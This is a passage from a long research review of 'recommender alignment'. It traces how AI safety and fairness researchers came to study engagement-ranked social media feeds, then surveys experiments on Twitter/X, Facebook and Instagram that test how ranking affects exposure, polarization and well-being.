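Another objection is to the word "alignment", which came to this research from work on advanced AI. If a man can't sleep because of his feed, calling the feed misaligned may make his trouble seem important mainly because it resembles a future AI catastrophe. It may also reduce him to a case that safety researchers cite to make their predictions more believable. Researchers with this motive might neglect harms that don't resemble the catastrophe, such as a classifier misreading someone's dialect.

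No critic seems to have published this argument against recommender research in particular. Dobbe and colleagues come closest, observing that writing on existential risk has concentrated on the value alignment problem, but they don't accuse anyone of borrowing prestige from it.

Some evidence still supports the objection. Vendrov and Nixon argued for recommender work mainly because it would be useful for AGI, so weak evidence of present harm hardly affected their argument. Russell also uses feeds mainly as an illustration.

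The objection fits the later papers less well. *What are you optimizing for?* makes its argument without mentioning AGI, and the 2022 survey gives alignment no priority over fairness or well-being. Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, also describes engagement as a proxy that fails users, without appealing to future AI. So people can reach this diagnosis without using the word "alignment", and those who do use it needn't share Russell's fears.

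The word "alignment" may do more harm by obscuring who is responsible. If a feed acts on behalf of an advertising company, it is aligned when it keeps people awake and earns the company more money. Stray and colleagues avoid this conclusion by counting the goals of users and society too. But when a company knowingly puts its own goals ahead of its users', calling the result an alignment failure makes a business decision sound like an engineering mistake.

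## Why researchers from both communities joined, and where they parted

Few people who worked on feeds have publicly explained why. It is easier to find out who worked with whom, because authors list their employers and thank the people who commented on their drafts.

### Who worked with whom

Smitha Milli is the clearest case of a researcher moving between the two communities. At Berkeley she co-wrote the safety paper on inverse reward design with Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others. She then published the Twitter notification model at FAccT, the fairness conference. One of her co-authors, Moritz Hardt, had worked on a fairness textbook with Narayanan, and the model builds on Jacobs and Wallach's ideas about measurement. Milli and colleagues also thank Tom Everitt, a safety researcher who later helped develop path-specific objectives, for comments on a draft.

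Jonathan Stray came to recommender alignment from outside both communities. He had developed graphics algorithms for Adobe, worked as an editor at the Associated Press and taught in a joint computer science and journalism programme at Columbia, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jonathan Stray*. He was at the Partnership on AI when he began publishing on recommender alignment, and later joined CHAI.

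| Work | Where it appeared | Safety researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on values engineering | Workshop on participatory machine learning, 2020 | Hadfield-Menell, plus Vendrov and Nixon, unnamed until 2021 | Stray and Adler, Partnership on AI |
| Twitter notification model | FAccT, 2021 | Milli; Everitt commented | Hardt (fairness), Belli (Twitter) |
| Penalty on preference shifts | ICML, a general machine learning conference, 2022 | All four authors; Krueger and Milli commented | Stray commented |
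| Survey of values | Journal on recommender systems, 2024 | Hadfield-Menell | Ekstrand (fairness) and 20 others |

The group working on values was more mixed than the group working on algorithms. The paper on preference shifts by Carroll and colleagues came entirely from Russell's circle at Berkeley, though Hadfield-Menell had moved to MIT by then.

The 2022 survey had a different mix of authors. Of the nine from universities, two worked in psychiatry, two at an institute for information law, two in information science and two in computer science, and the ninth was Stray. Only Stray and Hadfield-Menell had been at CHAI. CHAI's notice describes the survey as a collaboration between industry, academia and civil society, which is more accurate than calling it a meeting of safety and fairness researchers, because most of the 22 authors belonged to neither community.

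### The reasons people gave

Hadfield-Menell has explained his motives most fully. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, that his work on assistance games would help with that risk through "the extension of benefits that they have for near term concerns". Assistance games are mathematical models of a person and a machine that both pursue the person's goal, though only the person knows the goal at the start.

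He reasoned that researchers had long been able to check by hand whether their systems did what they wanted, because the systems stayed in laboratories where mistakes did little harm. Designers of deployed systems often have to get the details right the first time. He also wanted designers to be able to set goals that are hard to measure. He gave the example of a designer at Facebook who can't easily use behavioural data to tell the system what kinds of content the company would like to recommend.

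A researcher with these views doesn't have to choose between today's users and the distant future. But in Hadfield-Menell's example the system learns the company's goals, so a feed could meet his standard and still serve users badly. He did care about users, and the topics in Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), another podcast interview, include their lack of power over what platforms recommend to them, which is closer to the usual concerns of fairness research.

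Stray's motive doesn't fit neatly into either community. In his profile on Manifund, a fundraising website for projects, he mentions an earlier career in international peacebuilding and says he studies how AI affects conflict between groups "because it's a catastrophic risk". Safety researchers also worry about catastrophe, but usually one caused by an AI system pursuing the wrong objective. Stray worries about people fighting each other, which a feed could contribute to without being very capable.

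Fairness researchers who took part, such as Ekstrand, seem to have left no comparable statements. The explanations below are therefore partly guesswork.

### Four possible explanations

Working on feeds may have let researchers from both communities cooperate without agreeing about the future. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two arguments that keep the communities apart. The distraction argument is that worrying about catastrophes draws attention away from present harms. The scoping argument is that calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on.

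Both arguments are weaker when applied to feeds. Any harm feeds do is happening now, so a fairness researcher who thinks superhuman machines will never exist can still want to fix them. And because a feed ranks by a formula, researchers can turn a complaint that it buries new musicians into a change to that formula.

This is probably the best explanation, and it fits what Hadfield-Menell said, but it can't be complete. The health-care model that used cost as a proxy for need also harmed people immediately, yet it did not bring the two communities together in the same way. This is probably because the health-care model makes a prediction about each patient, while a feed keeps choosing what to show its users and learns from how they react, which makes it much closer to the kind of system safety researchers fear.

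Each community also had methods the other could use. Safety researchers had studied how to infer what people want from what they do, and how people may behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them. For example, a woman who knows her feed records every pause might hurry past a diet video she is curious about. Fairness researchers knew how to test whether a measure captures what it is meant to, and they asked who suffers when it doesn't. Milli and colleagues used methods of both kinds. But this better explains why the collaboration worked than why it began, since researchers can borrow a method by reading about it.

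Public anger about social media also helped to attract attention. Vendrov and Nixon opened their 2019 post with a former Facebook vice president's claim that the company's feedback loops were destroying how society works, and they counted public awareness and media interest among the reasons to expect support. It's much less clear that the anger brought in money. CHAI's founding grant came before the 2016 US election and wasn't aimed at feeds. Carroll and colleagues had funding from a US Office of Naval Research programme for young investigators. Facebook and Google did help to fund the Partnership on AI, and both had an obvious interest in what people said about recommenders.

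Finally, platforms employed many of the participants. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that thousands of people worldwide worked on recommenders, but fewer than 100 worked full-time on aligning them with users' values. That left many people who knew the systems well and might be persuaded to help. Milli and colleagues could use Twitter's data because they all worked for the company. Platform employment doesn't explain the research on preference shifts, which used only simulations.

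A more ordinary explanation is that a few people at or near CHAI knew each other. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and Carroll all worked with Russell, and Stray later joined the same center. Milli and Carroll both commented on Stray's essay on choices and preferences before he published it in March 2022, according to a CHAI notice. Feeds made it possible for the two communities to cooperate, but much less of that cooperation would probably have happened without these people.

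### How wide the bridge was

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how often the two communities work together across AI research as a whole. They collected papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, including FAccT and ICML, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They then mapped who had written papers with whom.

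They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. About 5% of the papers, or roughly 320, accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations inside one community rose to 89.7%.

The 83.1% figure may make the two communities look more separate than they are. Among researchers with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both sides, but Roytburg and Miller seem to have either put these researchers, who matter most to the question, on one side or left them out. The published percentages fit together exactly if everyone in the calculation counts as either safety or ethics. Of collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. So for every 100 collaborations among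 safety researchers, there were about 77 among ethics researchers and 36 between the communities, which means 177 of 213, or 83.1%, were within one community.

They don't report on recommender research separately, and their sample leaves out journals, so it can't include the 2022 survey. But their finding that a few people and papers connect the two communities matches the history of feeds quite well. Hadfield-Menell, for example, appears in three of the four rows of the table above.

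Fairness researchers outside these projects don't seem to have adopted the word "alignment" much. Carvalho wrote of a "recommender alignment problem" in 2022, but his simulation tested a typical safety question. Dobbe and colleagues used "value alignment" mainly to name something they were criticizing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's summary of *Better Feeds*, written by Narayanan, Stray and others in 2025, uses ordinary policy language, recommending detailed transparency about design, better user choices and defaults, and assessments of long-term impact (KGI, *Jonathan Stray*). Milli borrowed more from fairness research than fairness researchers seem to have borrowed from her field.

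Some safety researchers turned to other AI systems as language models improved. Carroll's 2022 paper was about feeds, but his 2024 paper on changing preferences was about AI systems in general. Stray is still at CHAI and is running a large experiment on AI and polarization, though he now studies search engines and language model assistants as well as social media.

Joe Edelman made a similar move from outside CHAI. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, he says his earlier work on social media began by asking what a recommender would need to know about people to recommend things that are really good for them. He now asks the same about language models. These are only three careers, but each person applied a question about feeds to newer systems.

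### Agentic systems at FAccT

In June 2023, 22 researchers tried to interest the fairness community in a broader class of systems with *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023). They argued that fairness researchers already tried to anticipate harms and should now prepare for software that acts with less and less human direction. Fourteen of the 22 worked at Cambridge, and none listed a company as an employer. Three of them, Micah Carroll, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, had already studied how recommenders might gain by changing their users.

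They avoided arguing about whether a given system is an agent. Instead, they treated agency as a matter of degree that increases with four characteristics:

- Underspecification: designers give the system a goal but don't tell it how to reach the goal.
- Directness of impact: the system affects the world without a person approving each action.
- Goal-directedness: the system behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve something measurable.
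- Long-term planning: the system makes decisions that depend on each other over time.

Almost any engagement-ranked feed scores fairly high on everything except long-term planning. The feed sorts posts by a number, and nobody at the company picks or approves the posts each user sees. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning also plans ahead, and Chan and colleagues note that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already put such systems into their products.

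They then described the danger in terms that fairness researchers already used, such as systemic, delayed harm, in which each decision matters little but together the decisions do a lot of damage. Their example was a single rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They put long-horizon recommenders in the same category.

They also connected agency to power, a central subject of fairness research. If companies hand more decisions to systems that need little supervision, the people who own and build those systems gain influence over more of society.

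Chan and colleagues expected fairness researchers to object that calling software an agent takes the blame away from the people who made it. They replied that a company can be responsible for an agent's behaviour, just as an employer can be liable for harm caused by someone it hired carelessly. They added that if we rule out the possibility of AI agency, we won't notice when we are giving up our own agency.

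The comparison with employers shows that a company can be responsible for a system that is an agent, but not that anyone will hold the company responsible. Courts can punish careless employers because the law allows it, whereas Chan and colleagues say that the development of agentic systems was effectively unregulated.

Another objection was that predicting increasingly agentic systems makes them seem inevitable and so weakens the case for stopping them. Chan and colleagues answered that a person can campaign to ban a technology while researching how to limit its harms in case the campaign fails. They suggested, for example, that systems above some threshold of agency might be kept out of sectors such as health care and criminal justice.

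Two of the authors had funding from philanthropies that support work on existential risk, including Open Philanthropy. A fairness researcher who accepted the distraction argument might have seen the paper as an attempt to recruit them. That would be somewhat unfair, since much of the paper deals with harms that fairness researchers had already documented. But one paper was unlikely to end the separation that Roytburg and Miller describe.

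### Where they disagreed

The main disagreements don't follow the line between the two communities. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, doubted that recommenders were a major problem. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a critic of value alignment, was at CHAI.

People disagree about whether engagement ranking does serious harm. Russell blamed it for a resurgence of fascism, while Vendrov and Nixon eventually conceded that the evidence for concrete harms was weak. Chan and colleagues wrote that social media is only suspected of worsening mental health and polarization, with evidence on both sides, but they wanted caution because the platforms are so large. Fairness researchers have firmer evidence about who gets exposure and whose dialect a classifier misreads, because they can count these things. The people who disagree may also have different questions in mind, since someone can believe that social media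 makes people miserable and still doubt that reordering the posts would help.

The researchers also disagree about whether a better objective would improve feeds. Milli, Stray and Carroll worked on the assumption that it could. Lazar and Dobbe doubted that any objective could settle whose values should count, and Lazar thought that companies would keep the profitable one. Evidence that a platform can change its objective, make users better off and lose little money would weaken the doubt about companies, but it wouldn't do much about the doubt over values, since somebody would still have chosen the objective.

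Researchers also dispute who should check whether a feed is doing harm. Milli and colleagues could study Twitter from the inside, and they thank a manager there for the "opportunity and freedom" to do it, which a manager could presumably also refuse. Outsiders can publish what they like, but Carroll and colleagues had to simulate their users. Chan and colleagues point to a proposal for a regulator that would examine algorithms before release, much as Russell and Nitzberg had proposed. They acknowledge that auditors usually study systems already in use, so they also suggest small trials and simulations before release. If a trial finds harm, researchers should look further, but finding none doesn't show that the system is safe.

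The researchers also disagree about whether anything learned from feeds applies to other AI systems. Vendrov and Nixon were counting on it to apply, Shah was unpersuaded, and Hadfield-Menell was somewhere in between. He told AXRP that building current systems as assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the available methods for tracking uncertainty about people's goals weren't good enough for systems powerful enough to be a threat. He thought researchers could still use the models to find which problems to work on, and he most wanted them to invest in estimating that uncertainty.

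## Whether engagement ranking harms users and society

People who blame feeds for harm tend to treat three claims as one: that ranking shows people things they wouldn't choose, that it changes their attitudes, and that it makes their lives worse. Any one of these can be true without the others. A user's feed may fill with quarrels they would rather skip without affecting their politics or sleep. A video may change someone's mind about nuclear power without harming them.

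There is fairly good evidence that feeds show people unwanted posts, at least about politics. Evidence on whether feeds change people's attitudes is mixed. Two large experiments that changed what a feed showed, without taking people off the platform, found no effect on well-being.

### What the algorithm picks

Smitha Milli and Micah Carroll, who had worked on hidden value and on preference shifts, audited Twitter's main feed with four colleagues in February 2023. CHAI funded the study, according to the preprint of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The team recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Users then rated both sets of tweets, mixed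 in random order.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Users' ratings | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | | −0.17 |
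| Reader's feelings about their own side | | +0.08 |
| "Do you want to be shown tweets like this?" | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the typical tweet from the algorithm was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The differences in the last row are much smaller. The typical political tweet from the algorithm would be less welcome than about 57% of the chronological political tweets, while the algorithm's tweets in general would be slightly more welcome than the chronological ones.

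Twitter's algorithm chose political tweets that people said they didn't want, and on other subjects it did about as well as no algorithm, or a little better. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) similarly found that users who spent time on both feeds were about equally satisfied with the algorithmic one (3.21) and the chronological one (3.23). They were most satisfied (3.38) in a stage when the researchers changed nothing, so perhaps they mainly disliked having their settings changed.

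Milli, Carroll and their colleagues also tested selecting tweets by users' stated preferences. From the twenty or so tweets each user had rated, they picked the ten the user wanted most. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection. Such a feed might therefore be more pleasant to read without being any fairer to the user's political opponents.

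The audit relied on volunteers, who were younger than Twitter users in general (53% were under 35, against 33% in a national survey) and more likely to be Democrats. It also captured only one moment, and people don't normally use Twitter by rating twenty tweets in a row.

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem using a different measure. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to each user from accounts they followed, and worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

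They compared the two lists by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If a user ranks caring first, then nature, tradition and security, while the algorithm favours security, then tradition, caring and nature, the correlation is −0.8. The real correlations were much weaker. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 with what the algorithm amplified. The correlation with amplified posts was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly above zero for Republicans.

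Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. The posts they replied to hardly fitted their values at all (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), and Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies far more weight than likes. A Democrat who argues with a post about immigration may therefore be shown more of them. This partly supports Narayanan's suspicion that weighting comments heavily favours quarrels. But replies were only 6.8% of the engagement, and the researchers had value labels for just 961 actions by 149 people, which suggests about 65 replies. They say this feedback loop still needs a causal test.

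### How researchers measure polarization

Most experiments on political attitudes measure affective polarization, usually with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. Someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 degrees. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) combines this gap with questions about social distance, which typically ask how someone would feel about, for example, a neighbour from the other party. The paper puts the average rise in the American gap at 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

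The measure is easy to compare across studies, but the gap can shrink for reasons few people would call progress. It shrinks, for example, if the woman above becomes disillusioned with her own party and lowers her rating of it from 75 to 60. The measure also leaves out what people think about taxes, wars or immigration. Stray and colleagues treat affective polarization as a threat to democracy, but acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence that it leads people to support political violence or undemocratic behaviour.

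### The 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments on feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics change what consenting users saw. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers expected this to reduce polarization over political issues. They reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. The users saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their issue polarization, affective polarization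 and political knowledge did not change significantly.

In another experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users, also for three months. This too had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions. In a news release from Princeton SPIA (2023), Guess said that ranking and viral sharing greatly affect people's experience on the platforms, but that there is limited evidence that they affect people's politics off the platforms.

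In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the idea of the echo chamber, first by measuring how common echo chambers were among all active adult Facebook users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of the content they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7% from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters from their own side.

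They then ran an experiment with 23,377 users from late September to late December 2020. For half of them, Facebook ranked everything from like-minded sources lower, including non-political posts. The share of like-minded content in their feeds fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. Most of the freed space went to sources on neither side, and the share from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. These users saw slightly less uncivil content, and less from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation. They were more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they did see.

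None of the eight main attitude measures changed. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all of them, and the experiment could detect a change of about 0.02 in affective polarization, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result.

The lack of a measurable effect may be partly because the change was small. The average user in the experiment went from seeing 143 like-minded posts a day to 92, but only about 7% of what the median Facebook user sees is political. If the same share applies here, people lost roughly four political posts a day from their own side, and they still watched television and talked to their friends. Nyhan and colleagues mention this explanation, and add that persuasion is always hard and even harder in the middle of a presidential election.

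### The dispute over emergency measures

After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the report on chronological feeds had not taken these changes into account. The experiment's control group used Facebook's algorithm, and they show that the changes systematically reduced the misinformation that group saw.

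Suppose that 3% of posts come from untrustworthy sources in both a chronological feed and Facebook's normal algorithmic feed. If emergency measures cut the algorithmic figure to 2%, an experiment run during those weeks will find 50% more untrustworthy content in chronological feeds. The algorithm does better only while the emergency measures last, but a reader could easily conclude that it generally protects people from misinformation.

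Courthouse News reported that *Science*, which had published the original study, printed the critique with an editorial and a letter from the original authors. Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely.

The critique is mainly about what people saw. It doesn't show that the results on attitudes were wrong, but it weakens them a little. If Facebook's usual algorithm polarizes people more than the emergency version did, comparing the emergency version with a chronological feed would understate the usual effect. This is less of a problem for the experiment on like-minded sources, because Facebook's algorithm ranked both groups' feeds and the emergency changes presumably reached both.

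### Switching X's algorithm on

The 2020 experiments all removed something from the feeds of people who had been using ranked feeds for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of moving people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. X lets users choose between the two, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without needing X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the feeds for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 3,759 of these users had been using the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one.

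Here are the effects of a switch, in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed where they were:

| Outcome | Chronological to algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
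| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

All the results in the first column are statistically significant except those for polarization and well-being, and none in the second column are. Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, and turning it off didn't move them back.

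The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed more posts by political activists and cut the share from news organizations from 27% to 11%. It also favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and they would still see those activists' posts if they returned to the chronological feed, which shows posts from everyone they follow. Consistent with this explanation, people who had switched to the algorithm had about 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds after the experiment than people who had not.

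This also suggests that the Twitter audit underestimated the algorithm's effect. Its baseline was the accounts people followed, and the algorithm had probably already influenced whom they followed.

The effect on opinions calls for caution because it comes from the smaller group, who had actively chosen the chronological feed before the study and so may be unusual. They were older and better educated on average. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits such as personality. The effect also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, though the sample was too small to be sure. The study covers only one platform in one summer, but earlier work it cites showed that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

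People of any party should worry that one company's choice of ranking can move some users to the right without anybody having voted for it, which is Lazar's concern about the power of platforms. The shift is not a harm in itself, and a conservative might welcome it. Affective polarization did not change at all, so a researcher who had measured only that would have reported that X's algorithm has no political effect.

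### Well-being and time spent

The Twitter audit shows that ranking affects people's mood, at least briefly. Readers felt angrier after seeing the algorithm's tweets, and somewhat sadder and more anxious. They also felt happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, so the algorithm seems to have chosen tweets that provoked stronger feelings of every kind the researchers asked about. Milli and her colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less upset, reasoning that platforms select for whatever brings users back.

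These moments don't seem to add up to a change in how people's lives are going, at least not one that surveys can detect. In the X experiment, well-being was about the same after seven weeks on either feed. Stray and colleagues also found no effect on well-being in their six-month trial of alternative rankings. They cite work that asked people how they felt during the day and found lower well-being around the times people used Twitter, but this was a correlation, and people may open Twitter because they are already bored or unhappy.

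A small average effect can still hide serious harm to a few users, though. Suppose ranking lowers the well-being of one user in a hundred by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the other 99. The average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, which the X experiment would almost certainly have missed, but on a platform with 200 million users, two million people would be harmed. To detect harm to people like the woman in the earlier example, whose feed is 90% diet videos, researchers would have to identify them in advance and study them separately. The experiments above also recruited American adults, so they are a poor guide to the effects on teenagers.

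Other experiments pay people to leave a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomized experiments of this kind, run before the 2020 election. This design can show whether people feel better without Facebook, but it can't isolate the effect of ranking. People who deactivate their accounts also lose family photos, local buy-and-sell groups and advertisements, any of which could affect their mood. The same limitation applies to political effects. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization, whereas turning off the algorithm in 2020 did not.

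Compulsive use is harder to study this way. People spend more time on ranked feeds. Facebook and Instagram users spent substantially less time on the platforms when they lost their ranked feeds, and X users who gained one were 5 percentage points less likely to reduce their use. We would expect this if ranked feeds were more enjoyable, but also if they made it harder to stop scrolling. Time spent can't distinguish enjoyment from compulsion, which is also why it makes a poor ranking objective. Asking people beforehand how long they want to spend, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, would help.

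### How much a null result shows

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the 2020 project, say in the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* that changing an algorithm for a few months probably won't change people's political attitudes. They say nobody knows why. The change may have been too brief, or the platforms may have been around long enough to have already had their effects.

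Experiments that change one user's feed at a time also miss the effect of ranking on what people post. Suppose politicians write more insults because ranking rewards them, so that insults rise from 10% to 20% of all political posts. The algorithm also favours insults, so they make up 25% of the political posts in a ranked feed. Moving one user to a chronological feed cuts insults from 25% to 20% of the political posts she sees, but if no platform ranked by engagement, the figure would be 10%. The experiment measures only 5 points of a 15-point effect, because politicians do not change what they post when one user's feed changes. Milli and her colleagues make the same point about the 2020 studies.

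The arguments that experiments are too short and miss changes in creators' behavior are good ones, but they could explain away a null result from any experiment that researchers can currently run. Someone who believed that engagement ranking makes people kinder could also say that three months was too short to see the effect. It is also unclear whether changes in creators' behavior would make the measured harm too low or too high. If every platform switched to chronological feeds, some politicians might tone down their posts, but spammers might post more often to stay at the top.

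It is sensible to treat null results as some evidence against harm. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that engagement ranking seriously polarizes people. She also thinks a three-month trial on scattered users would find nothing 60% of the time if ranking has this effect, and 95% of the time if it doesn't. After one null result, she should lower her estimate to about 39%. Three independent null results would lower it to about 20%. The 2020 experiments weren't independent, since they shared a company, an election and a basic design, so her estimate should end up between about 20% and 39%.

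She could avoid changing her mind by insisting that a null result was 95% likely whether or not her belief is true. But she would then be admitting that these experiments can't test her belief, and she would need other evidence for it.

Some explanations for the null results have also become weaker since 2023. X's algorithm changed opinions about Ukraine in only seven weeks. Stray and colleagues' trial lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, a change that the experiment on like-minded sources could probably have detected. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results depended on how many years someone had been on Facebook, which counts slightly against the theory that the harm had already been done. The explanation that has held up best is that removing an algorithm doesn't reverse its earlier effects, since X's users kept following the accounts it had introduced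 them to.

The argument that creators would adapt to a new ranking remains mostly untested. Stray and colleagues rely on it when they predict that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than their trial did. A company could test it by changing the ranking for everyone in a few countries and leaving it unchanged in similar ones. If politicians in the countries with the new ranking were just as insulting two years later, and voters felt no warmer toward the other side, the expectation that creators would adapt would have been wrong.

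## What happened when the ranking objective was changed

The most direct way to learn whether a better objective would improve feeds is to change the objective and see what happens. Facebook changed the objective for its whole News Feed in 2018, and researchers have since done the same for thousands of volunteers.

### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would aim to help people interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming videos and articles was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Facebook couldn't measure how each post affected people's well-being, so it used a proxy called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

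Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe Facebook's scoring in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, a message or any other reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

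The documents also show a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. The change mostly worked commercially. In tests that August, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

Posts in the feed became angrier. BuzzFeed published a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If each share and comment earned 30 points, the post scored as much as one with 870,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

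Peretti had a stake in this, since BuzzFeed's traffic had just fallen by 13%. But Facebook's own data scientists agreed with him. They found that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Parties may have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own negativity, but parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

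MSI doesn't seem to have improved well-being either. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users of the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months. The test could have missed effects of publishers writing for the new ranking, because people on the old ranking saw those posts too.

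Newspapers paid most attention to the emoji reactions. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that from 2017 Facebook counted an angry face as much as five likes. The Cato Institute replied that Facebook gave every reaction other than a like this weight, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Angry faces therefore added little to the average post's score. They could still change the order of political posts, since a post with 200 angry faces and 20 likes would score 1,020 and rank above one with 300 likes. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero.

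Facebook's data scientists also wanted to remove a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. The company did this for civic and health posts in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a memo by the employee who had briefed him. Facebook had adopted MSI as a stand-in for well-being, but two years later it was unwilling to give up much MSI for a change meant to reduce false and divisive posts.

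A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", some of which had been growing for decades. That is true, but the data scientists had made a much smaller claim. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, answered better by saying that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company employs a team to catch them.

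### Reranking hostile posts on X

MSI rewarded certain kinds of user behaviour, but a ranker can also score posts by their content. Language models can now do this fast enough to reorder a feed while it loads.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. Volunteers installed a browser extension that let the researchers alter their feeds without X's help. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

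The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added more to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, 0 to 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
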